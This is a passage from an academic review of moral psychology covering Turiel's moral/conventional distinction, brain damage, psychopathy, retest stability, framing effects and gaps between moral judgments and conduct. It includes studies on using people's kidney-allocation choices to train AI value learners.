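By Turiel's criteria, a child has made a moral judgment if she thinks the act is wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher says. Turiel and his collaborators got their findings about hitting and pajamas with versions of this test. Stich, one of Turiel's leading critics, calls these findings a major achievement.

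Turiel's followers attribute the distinction to children's experience of harm. In one experiment described by Rottman and Young, young children heard about a strange animal that felt pain when someone petted it, and another that enjoyed being hit. They condemned the petting and allowed the hitting. The children were evidently judging by the animal's suffering rather than a memorised list of forbidden acts, which is compatible with the view that they learn what is wrong by seeing who gets hurt.

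Daniel Kelly, Stich and their colleagues challenged the distinction in 2007 with harms less common on the playground. Participants were more willing to accept the whipping of negligent sailors if it happened centuries ago than if it happened today, and more willing to accept a teacher spanking a pupil if the principal allowed it. Turiel's test would class these judgments as partly conventional, although they are about physical harm. A defender of the distinction could reply that people may think whipping was once necessary to keep a ship safe, in which case they would be applying the same moral principle to different facts. That reply is less plausible for the spanking, because the principal's permission does not make it hurt less.

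Other findings also make the distinction between moral and conventional rules less clear. Rottman and Young report that vegetarian children think eating meat is wrong because it harms animals, but don't condemn everyone who does it. Children aged three to nine did not consider it intrinsically wrong to hurt the feelings of someone from another group. In a study Turiel himself co-authored, first- and second-graders thought it wrong to wear pajamas to school even if an authority allowed it.

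The best-known dispute is about whether people morally condemn acts they consider harmless. The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that orthodox Hindus in India considered it a serious offence for a widow to eat fish regularly. Turiel replied that these Hindus did see a harm, because they thought fish might lead her to have sex, which would make her dead husband's spirit suffer. Haidt therefore asked people in Brazil and Philadelphia about acts such as eating one's dead dog, including whether anyone was harmed. Many poorer participants said no one was harmed but still condemned the acts.

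Stich argues that these researchers were talking past each other. Shweder asked whether an act was a sin and whether anyone should stop or punish it, questions that Turiel's school considers irrelevant. Haidt left out the question about authority. So neither had shown that the judgments he counted as moral would pass Turiel's test. But Stich adds in a footnote that two later studies used the test outside the West, and people's judgments about some harmless taboo violations passed it, so Haidt seems to have been right.

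This evidence weakens Dwyer's argument for nativism. If being wrong everywhere, being wrong whatever the authorities say and causing harm often occur without one another, children may be learning several things separately rather than drawing a single distinction. The early results with swings and pajamas still hold, but they are consistent with all four positions on innateness.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

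The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, helps people use emotion to make decisions. Adults who suffer damage there often keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules but show little guilt or sympathy. In the strong version of Hauser's theory, emotion only follows moral judgment, so these patients' moral judgments should be normal.

In 2007, Michael Koenigs and his colleagues, including Hauser, gave 50 short scenarios to six such patients, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The three groups gave similar answers to practical questions without a moral element and to dilemmas like the Switch case. They also agreed about easy cases of personal violence, such as pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. But the six patients were much more likely to approve of the violence in hard cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers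 will not find and kill everyone in hiding.

This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of Hauser's theory but not with the weaker one. It also limits what emotion can explain, since the patients still condemned the murder of the boss. They may have relied on rules they had learned before their injuries.

It is also uncertain whether the patients approved because they felt less. In another 2007 study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients with similar damage play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks like more anger. In 2010, Liane Young and her colleagues found that such patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, unusually leniently. The damage therefore seems to affect how people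 use information about intentions as well as how they respond to violence.

Two patients who suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months are more informative about development. Steven Anderson and his colleagues reported in 1999 that, as adults, both stole, lied and showed little remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. We cannot tell from two cases whether the patients never felt the emotions through which children learn moral rules, as Prinz could say, or whether the injury destroyed part of an innate moral faculty, as a nativist could say.

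### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. If psychopaths know what is wrong and do it anyway, they may have intact moral competence but impaired motivation.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not distinguish moral rules from conventions. They treated breaches of both as wrong even if an authority allowed them, and Blair suspected that they were trying to show how much they respected rules. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues made condemning everything a worse strategy by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores picked out the moral wrongs about as well as the others.

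Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Hauser found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders also judged trolley-style dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. Other studies have found somewhat more approval of harmful acts among some psychopaths, so it is safest to conclude that their judgments are much closer to normal than their conduct. This favours theories on which people can reach a verdict without strong feeling. Prinz and Haidt could answer that psychopaths merely repeat what others call wrong, much as a colour-blind person can learn that tomatoes are red. To test this, researchers would need cases in which psychopaths could not rely on verdicts they had already heard.

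### What a selective deficit could show

Neither patients with ventromedial damage nor psychopaths show a loss of moral judgment alone. The patients make poor decisions about money and plans as well as unusual judgments about violence, and psychopaths have other difficulties, such as trouble learning from punishment. A clearer case of a damaged moral faculty would be someone who understood causes, intentions and other people's feelings normally, and could apply the rules of chess or traffic, but could no longer tell permissible harms from forbidden ones.

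Even a patient who had lost only the ability to make moral judgments would not show that the moral faculty was innate. A stroke can leave people unable to read although they still see, speak and even write normally. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people learned it, so nobody is born with a faculty for reading. The brain can evidently develop specialised processes for a learned skill. A selective moral deficit would be evidence that adults have a separate moral faculty, but *general learning* could explain that faculty just as well as the three nativist positions. Failure to find such a deficit would not refute nativism either, because an innate faculty could share brain regions with other abilities.

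## Asking the same moral question again or in other words

When a judgment conflicts with a proposed moral principle, a defender of the principle can call the judgment a performance error. Researchers can estimate how common such errors are by asking people the same question twice. If someone approves of an act one week and condemns it the next without learning anything new about it, at most one of the two answers can express a settled principle.

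### The same dilemma a week later

In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults to say yes or no to the same five sacrifices in two sessions at least eight days apart. The number of sacrifices a person approved of in one session correlated with the number in the other at 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Helzer and colleagues considered this highly consistent. But a person's total can stay the same even when her answers change. If she approves of two sacrifices in the first session and two different ones in the second, she has changed four of her five answers.

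In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) therefore looked at dilemmas one by one. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to rate six sacrifices twice, six to eight days apart. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and a verdict counted as reversed if it crossed the midpoint. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make people less likely to remember the stories.

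| Dilemma | What the agent would have to do | Correlation | Changed rating | Reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Redirect poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that a guard frees the rest | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the hiding place | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
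| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient and give his organs to five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The average correlation is the same as in the earlier study, but Helzer and colleagues correlated people's totals, in which some chance variation cancels out, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged the correlations for single dilemmas.

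Correlations can also mislead about how often people contradict themselves. Transplant has the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation, probably because most people condemn the surgeon. When people hardly differ from one another, a few changed answers are enough to lower the correlation. The reversal rate is easier to interpret. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that, at this rate, a psychologist who uses a single dilemma to decide whether someone is a utilitarian would classify about one person in seven differently a week later.

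Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to dilemmas, which philosophers designed to be hard, were about as stable as answers to general moral statements. He had expected the dilemma answers to be less stable. The data on general statements already existed and came from two questionnaires given to other samples, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that people waver only about dilemmas.

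### Did people have reasons to change?

A person who reverses her verdict because she has found a good argument has not made a performance error. To check for such reasoned changes, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of the same people a third time, after another week.

People who had reversed a verdict between the first and second sessions were more likely than others to reverse it again by the third, with odds about five times as high. A change of mind based on reasons should usually last longer than that. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who would change.

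The researchers also asked people whether they had thought about the scenarios or discussed them outside the study, and whether this had changed their minds. About 16% said it had. These people made 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions, which is little more than their share.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasons explain only a small part of the instability. That seems right, although their questions would have missed some reasons. Someone who noticed a new consideration while rereading the story about the baby would have answered no when asked if she had thought about it outside the study. People are also often wrong about why they changed an answer.

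### What repetition can remove

If most changes are noise, asking more often should help. Suppose Leila has a settled view that the man on the pier should lure the shark away from the five swimmers. On any given day, there is a probability *e* that she will answer against this view because she is tired or has misread the question. Suppose also that a lapse on one day does not make a lapse on another day more likely. Two of her answers differ if exactly one of them is a lapse:

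Probability that two answers differ = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

In the Shark case, 16% of people reversed their verdicts. If *e* is the chance that any one answer is a lapse, setting 2*e*(1 − *e*) equal to 0.16 gives an *e* of about 0.09. The reversal rate is nearly twice the lapse rate because either answer can be the lapse.

If Leila answers five times and we take the majority, we get her view wrong only if at least three of the answers are lapses:

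Probability that the majority is wrong = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵ ≈ 0.006

Five answers thus reduce the error from 9% to about 0.6%. Even three reduce it to about 2%.

The calculation assumes that everyone has a settled view and the same rate of lapses. But 16% of people would also reverse their verdicts if 68% never wavered and the other 32% had no view and tossed a mental coin each time. We can learn nothing about a coin-tosser's values from the majority of her five answers. We can't tell these two possibilities apart with two or three answers from each person, but we can with five. About 6% of people will split three to two if everyone is like Leila, compared with about 20% if a third of them toss coins.

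The data from the third session fit both versions of the noise explanation. When Leila contradicts herself, her second answer is as likely as her first to be the lapse, so she has an even chance of changing again the next time. With the average reversal rate of 14%, someone who gave the same answer twice has only about an 8% chance of changing at the third session. The odds of changing at that session are therefore about eleven times as high for people who had already changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a fivefold difference, but their analysis also allowed for differences between people and between dilemmas, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, we would expect a smaller ratio if most of the changes were noise and some of them lasted.

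Reversals were also spread widely. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of people reversed none of their verdicts, 33% reversed one, 16% two and 5% three or more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse, and reversals had been independent of each other, the figures would have been 41%, 40%, 16% and 4%. The sample therefore contained few people who habitually wavered. Most people seem to be fairly steady, but to slip or have no firm view on one or two dilemmas.

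### Who should get the kidney?

Researchers who want AI systems to help allocate scarce medical resources have run longer retests. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of the details shuffled. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second.

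When nearly everyone preferred the same patient, people repeated their own choice at least 99% of the time. They were less consistent when opinion was divided. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly relative who depended on her, and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours afterwards, but had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. People split 53% to 47% between the two, and about 14% of answers differed from the one the same person gave most often. Boerstler and colleagues put the average rate of such differences for controversial pairs at around 10–18% across the two studies.

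This rate can't be compared directly with the reversal rates in the sacrificial dilemmas, because a departure from a person's most common answer corresponds to a single lapse, *e*, whereas a reversal is a disagreement between two answers. If 14% of answers are lapses, two answers to the same question will disagree about 24% of the time. By this measure, people were less stable about the hard kidney cases than about most of the sacrificial dilemmas.

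Carelessness does not explain this well. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice and could go back to change it, but they did so in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used these weights to calculate how close each choice was for that person. People changed their answers more often when the two patients came out nearly equal, whereas Leila's probability of a lapse was fixed. A value learner can therefore infer from frequent contradictions that a person considers the two options almost equally good.

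Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind, in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's most common answer, depending on the pair of patients. To look for changes in how people decide, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choices for thousands of other pairs. Predictions for the same person matched less often the further apart the sessions were, although the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

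The fitted models can change slightly in this way even when a person's values don't, because 60 answers are too few to determine her weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect with simulated participants who each applied one fixed rule without error. In the second study, models of the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of pairs on average, compared with 80–83% for real people. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from fitting them to so few answers, and noisy answers could account for some of the rest.

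Keswani and colleagues next tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. They compared 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with 147 people who were relatively stable in both respects. Neural networks that were each trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would contradict the next day.

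Predictions for the unstable group also grew worse over time. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate rose with the number of questions the person had answered since. The rise was statistically significant in three of four tests. Constant noise would make predictions bad but not progressively worse, so the rise is better evidence that people were changing how they decide. But they may also have become more careless, which would make predictions worse without any change in their values.

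Even a real change can be hard to interpret. The more stable participants gradually came to rely on whichever detail mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have tired of weighing eight details, in which case the earlier answers were better. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and suggest also collecting people's reasons.

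### Order and wording

A framing effect occurs when a different wording or order changes people's answers although nothing morally relevant has changed. In the best-known example, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this description, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

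Order also affects people's judgments of trolley cases. People who judge the Footbridge case first are less willing to accept the sacrifice in the Switch case afterwards. This could be sensible, since a reader might learn something from the Footbridge case that makes her think harder about the Switch case.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as double effect. Learning from the first case does not explain this later effect well, because by then all the philosophers had seen the same cases, whatever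 the order, and should have learned the same things from them.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to reflect on different ways of describing a case before they answered. Reflection did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the question or had held a stable opinion on it before the study. Rawls wanted considered judgments to come from people who were careful and confident, but in this study care and confidence did little to prevent these effects.

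In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated from published experiments that about 80% of moral judgments stay the same when the frame changes. She argued that framing effects therefore do not show that our moral intuitions are generally unreliable. The disease problem, with its effect of 50 percentage points, makes framing effects look larger than they usually are.

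Even if 80% of people's judgments survive a change to any one of three unrelated features of a question, only about half would survive all three changes (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A judgment that survives every change of wording can still be wrong. And as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say of retests, we need more reliability where mistakes are more serious. An error rate of one in five might be tolerable in a survey of opinions about etiquette, but not in a rule for allocating kidneys.

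Psychologists have also suspected that passing influences, such as a bad smell in the room, affect moral judgment. The evidence for an effect of bad smells is now poor. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled published and unpublished experiments on disgust and found at most a tiny effect on moral judgment, which could have come entirely from journals' tendency to publish positive results.

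### Why more answers do not remove a framing effect

Repeating the question helped with Leila because her lapses were independent. An error caused by the question's wording is likely to recur each time she reads it. Suppose a survey says that the noise "will kill one swimmer", without mentioning that it will save five, and that this wording raises Leila's chance of answering against her own view from 9% to 60%. The majority of five answers will be wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 answers 85% of the time. Asking her more times makes the result more consistent but also more likely to be wrong.

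Asking more people does not help if the wording pushes most of them in the same direction. Even a survey of a million people would only give a very precise estimate of how people respond to that wording. A retest would not reveal the problem either, because people who respond to the same phrase each time will give stable answers.

To detect a framing effect, researchers have to vary the frame, for instance by describing the same choice once as lives saved and once as lives lost. If the answers differ, the wording affects them, but the comparison does not show which answer is closer to what people value. Averaging the two gives the right result only if the wordings push people equally far in opposite directions, and researchers cannot check that without already knowing the undistorted answer.

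A person may have no fixed verdict on a moral question. In *Moral preference reversals* (2024), which of two acts people judged more moral could change with the method of asking. The paper suggests that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot to suit the task, much as shoppers construct preferences between products. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) found that people also judged differently depending on whether a dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to consequences. A person may care about both but have no settled view about how much each should count until a question makes one of them prominent. Her answers would then vary because her moral competence leaves the matter open, rather than because of errors in performance. A learner that treats every variation as error around a fixed verdict would attribute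 to her a view she does not hold.

### A second look at matching cases

People can sometimes correct themselves if they get the chance. The 2026 study *Fallible but improvable* tested this with 1,313 people online. Each used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs.

That figure makes people look more inconsistent than they are, because it counts even a one-point difference. The average gap across all pairs was about one point. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that ratings of the same dilemma on a seven-point scale moved by nearly one point on average within a week. So ordinary noise, rather than the differences between the paired cases, may have caused much of the inconsistency.

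Participants then judged the cases again under one of three conditions. The researchers summed the gaps across each person's five pairs to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. The last column averages each person's percentage reduction, so it does not exactly match the change in the group averages.

| Second round | Average score before | Average score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens, as before | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
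| Both cases of a pair on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| The same, after people had seen their earlier answers and said whether they were consistent | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

Showing the cases together clearly helped. The further improvement from 38% to 48% was not statistically significant, so the explicit question about consistency may have added nothing. Across the three conditions, people removed 46% of their inconsistencies completely and left 30% unchanged. Some people acknowledged an inconsistency but left it in place, and others removed one without acknowledging it.

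This supports letting people reconsider their answers before anyone relies on them. Random noise alone would not have made the answers more consistent on average, so people must have been doing something to reconcile them. The study suggests that people care about treating like cases alike and will revise a judgment when the likeness is easy to see.

The revised judgments may be more consistent without being better. Suppose a man condemns a nurse for hiding a mistake but excuses a doctor who did the same. He can become consistent by condemning both or by excusing both. His inconsistency score falls to zero either way, so it does not show which judgment he should have revised. People also gave their second answers during the same short experiment. Nobody knows whether they would have given them again a month later, or whether some were just trying to look consistent to the researchers.

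The researchers also had to decide which cases were equivalent, and a participant might reasonably disagree. People left 30% of the inconsistencies alone, and some of these may reflect distinctions they wanted to keep. Conversely, people may suppress a distinction they really draw when they see two cases together, as may have happened with Ned and Oscar, whom few people told apart when they judged both in one session.

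*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two British experiments, with 814 and 1,623 participants, in which people recognised inconsistency more often in someone else's judgments than in their own. They spent longer examining the other person's answers, but this explained only a small part of the gap. Telling people that they would have to account for their assessments made no difference. The finding suggests that people who want to improve their judgments should discuss them with someone else rather than just reread them, though the experiments did not test whether discussion improves judgments.

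### Do moral choices form a ranking?

Instability would be a deeper problem if people's choices followed no coherent order. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without transitivity, a learner could not rank the options from best to worst.

Noise makes transitivity hard to test. If a woman chooses A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday, her values may be circular, or one choice may have been a mistake. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, by the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, therefore tested models that predict how often a person will choose each option.

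In one model, a person has a fixed ranking and makes errors, but in any comparison she chooses the option she ranks higher at least half the time. A stricter version allows only a few errors. In a third model, her ranking varies from moment to moment but is always transitive, so whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Suppose she chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. In the first model, she must then choose A over C at least 50% of the time. In the third, the minimum is 40%, because she must hold the other two preferences at the same moment at least 40% of the time.

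All 28 participants made choices consistent with both a fixed ranking and varying rankings. The strict version of the fixed ranking, which allows only occasional slips, fit their choices poorly, and a statistical comparison favoured varying rankings. The study found no evidence of circular moral preferences, even among people whose answers were far from stable, but 28 participants are too few to show how common such preferences are in the population.

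The difference between the models affects what a majority of repeated answers means. If Leila has one ranking and makes random errors, the majority in each comparison recovers it. But suppose her ranking varies, and she spends a third of her time preferring A to B to C, a third preferring B to C to A, and a third preferring C to A to B. Her ranking is coherent at every moment, but she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A learner that takes the majority in every comparison will therefore conclude that her values are circular.

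## Moral judgment compared with conduct

Repeating or rewording a question only gives researchers more answers. A woman who says five times that it is wrong to hurt a stranger for money might still do it when someone offers her the money. Her conduct is a second source of evidence about what she values, and it may contradict her answers.

In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies that compared people's moral reasoning with what they did. Roughly three-quarters found a relationship. There was clear evidence that delinquents reasoned less maturely than other young people, and weaker evidence that moral reasoning was related to honesty and generosity. But much of this research graded people on how they justified their answers, as Kohlberg did. Two people with the same grade can disagree about whether to steal, so the review cannot show how often people do what they judge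 to be wrong.

When people do act against their stated judgments, there are at least four possible explanations. Take Nadia, who says that anyone who finds a wallet should return it, and then keeps one:

- Weak motivation: she thinks keeping it is wrong, but she wants the money more.
- Self-serving reinterpretation: she persuades herself that this case is different because the owner must be rich.
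- An incomplete question: nobody mentioned that returning the wallet would take her a whole day, and she thinks that matters.
- Empty words: she never cared about returning wallets and gave the respectable answer.

Someone who wants to learn Nadia's values needs to know why her conduct did not match her answer. They should trust her answer if she meant it but was too weakly motivated to act on it, and her conduct if she did not mean what she said.

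### A coin toss in private

In 1997 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people would favour themselves when they could do so secretly. Each participant divided two tasks between himself and another participant, who did not exist. One task could earn raffle tickets, while the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants were told that the other person would think chance had decided. In experiments of this kind, 70% to 80% of people took the better task, though fewer than 10% said afterwards that this was the most moral way to decide. They evidently did not approve of what they had done, which suggests that their motivation to act morally was weak. But they may have thought their choice was permissible, even if it was not the most moral one.

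In another version, the researchers told participants that most people think it fairest to give both participants an equal chance at the better task, and supplied a coin. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten took the better task. If the tosses had been fair, the chance of at least nine of the ten winning would have been about 1%. The tossers still rated their decision as more moral than the others rated theirs. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

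Some people who tossed the coin may have decided what heads meant only after seeing the result. But when Batson's group labelled the sides, most people who tossed it still took the better task, so some of them must have ignored the result or tossed again. When people tossed the coin in front of a mirror, only half took the better task. Seeing themselves may have made it harder to overlook the conflict between their behaviour and their own standards. The samples were small, but the results suggest that people can hold on to a principle by not looking closely at how they apply it.

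*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation*, an article on duty and self-interest, argues that self-interest affects the judgment itself, because people consider what they could lose by a judgment while they are forming it. An employee may hesitate to conclude that she wronged a colleague because she would then have to admit it. If so, her judgments about other people's cases are better evidence of her principles than her judgments about her own. Rawls excluded judgments from people with something to gain for the same reason.

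### Shocks for money

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, raised the stakes. They gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that another volunteer was due to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken or cancel it. A random multiplier could turn whatever was left at the end into as much as £200. Participants had met the other volunteer and felt a mild shock themselves, and after each choice they watched the volunteer's hand react. (The volunteer was working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks earlier.)

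Everyone kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Of 26 people who only read a short description, 7% said they would keep any, and the average was £1.53. Most people do not expect this difference. When the researchers described the experiment to another 88 people, 74% predicted that participants would do less harm if the shocks were real.

The gap may come from an incomplete question rather than from weak motivation when the money is real. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the hypothetical version more detailed in stages. In the most detailed one, people met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and made all 20 choices, knowing that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as people had in the real experiment. Only 15 people took part in this version, but the result suggests that a fuller question can close the gap without any real temptation.

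The short description also asked only whether people would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money. The reported average and spread are what we would expect if two of the 26 people kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. In the real experiment, people could spend part of the money, and they paid an average of 37p per shock. Someone willing to pay half the money could not say so in the short version, so some of the eightfold difference may come from the form of the question.

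Brain scans also suggest that people answer hypothetical questions by imagining the situation. *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012) reports that real and hypothetical decisions both engaged a network associated with empathic concern. But hypothetical decisions relied more on regions involved in imagination, while real ones relied more on regions important for emotion and social life. When a description is short, people have to imagine more of the situation, and they may imagine it wrongly.

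### Mice, meals and human volunteers

In trolley cases the person who decides gains nothing, so greed can't explain a gap between words and conduct. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, set up a real version of such a case. They told 192 Belgian students that in 20 seconds a machine would give a very painful shock to five mice in a cage, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

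In a commentary, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) compared this with their own earlier experiment, in which the victims were children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch to save five children from losing a meal, but one other child would then lose a meal.

| Choice | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some money and let a stranger receive shocks | 7% | 100% |
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
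| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| The same (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

People were more willing to act than they had predicted when mice were at stake and less willing when meals were, so there is no simple rule for predicting conduct from answers. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals were a poor test of willingness to harm. The experiment gave the orphanage extra meals whatever participants did, and the children would eat them weeks later on another continent.

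The mouse experiment has a weakness too, because many students doubted that the machine would shock anything. On average they were 55% certain that it would not, though only 12 were completely certain. Colman and colleagues suspect that the deception was hard to believe because Stanley Milgram's fake shocks are so famous. Most students still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

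Even if people on average act differently from how they answer, a person's answers might still predict how she acts compared with other people. Bostyn and colleagues also asked the students to judge ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. These judgments predicted what students said they would do about the mice, but did not significantly predict what students actually did. Evans and Brandt compared how well the judgments predicted the students' answers and their actions, and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted that their study was too small for that comparison.

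Later studies found more of a connection. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 volunteers decide whether two people would receive a real, painful shock or a third person would receive it instead. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted these choices "moderately", according to the paper, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

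For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), the economist David Dickinson retested 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier. This time, the trolley destroyed real $1 bonuses belonging to other participants. People who had consistently chosen the smaller loss in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely than others to do so again. But people who had pulled the lever when it would do more harm than good were not clearly more likely to repeat that choice. The stakes were small, but the first result suggests that the hypothetical answers given at least four years earlier were not just noise.

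Correlations like these probably understate the connection between judgment and conduct. *Beyond Trolleyology* points out that many studies compare a single answer with a single act, and chance affects both. The standard correction is:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answer × reliability of the act)

If the measures of judgment and conduct both have a reliability of 0.66 (the average Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for single dilemmas), a true correlation of 0.5 between judgment and conduct will appear in the data as 0.33.

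In the experiment with human volunteers, each participant watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. They had not necessarily changed their principles, because by then someone had already suffered. Other participants thought that two people in pain at least have each other, or preferred to leave the matter to fate. Standard dilemmas leave out who suffered last time, so these reasons also support the explanation that the hypothetical question was incomplete.

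There is weaker evidence that some answers to hypothetical dilemmas are empty words. The students with more callous personalities were more willing to sacrifice someone in the ordinary dilemmas but no more likely to redirect the shock to the single mouse. Dickinson similarly found that "dark" traits such as sadism predicted harmful choices in hypothetical dilemmas but not when real bonuses were at stake. Perhaps some people give answers that make them look tough or kind. Bostyn and colleagues mention this as one possibility but did not test it.

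### Ethics professors and everyday life

Comparing professional ethicists with other professors helps test whether people fall short of their principles because they have not thought enough about ethics. In 2014 Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of nearly 600 American professors. In it, 60% of ethicists said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields.

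Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors in other fields to condemn eating meat, but only 8 points less likely to have eaten it, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance. Ethicists may find meat hard to resist, or an argument may have changed what they say without changing what they care about. These figures don't show that any particular ethicist was inconsistent, since the ethicists who ate meat could all be among the 40% who did not object to it.

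The survey also asked professors about answering students' emails, and most claimed to answer nearly all of them. When Schwitzgebel and Rust sent emails that appeared to come from students, ethicists and non-ethicists alike answered only about 60%. Spam filters may have caught some, but people also seem to remember their own conduct as better than it was. This is evidence for self-serving reinterpretation and a reason to distrust studies that rely on self-reported behaviour.

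Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which they condemned more strongly and reported doing less. Stricter moral opinions can therefore go with stricter conduct, though people who already avoid meat may also be drawn to ethics.

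In 2014 Wilhelm Hofmann and his colleagues contacted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. To rely less on memory, they asked whether participants had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour. About 29% of the roughly 13,000 responses described such an event. Religious people reported moral and immoral acts about as often as nonreligious people did.

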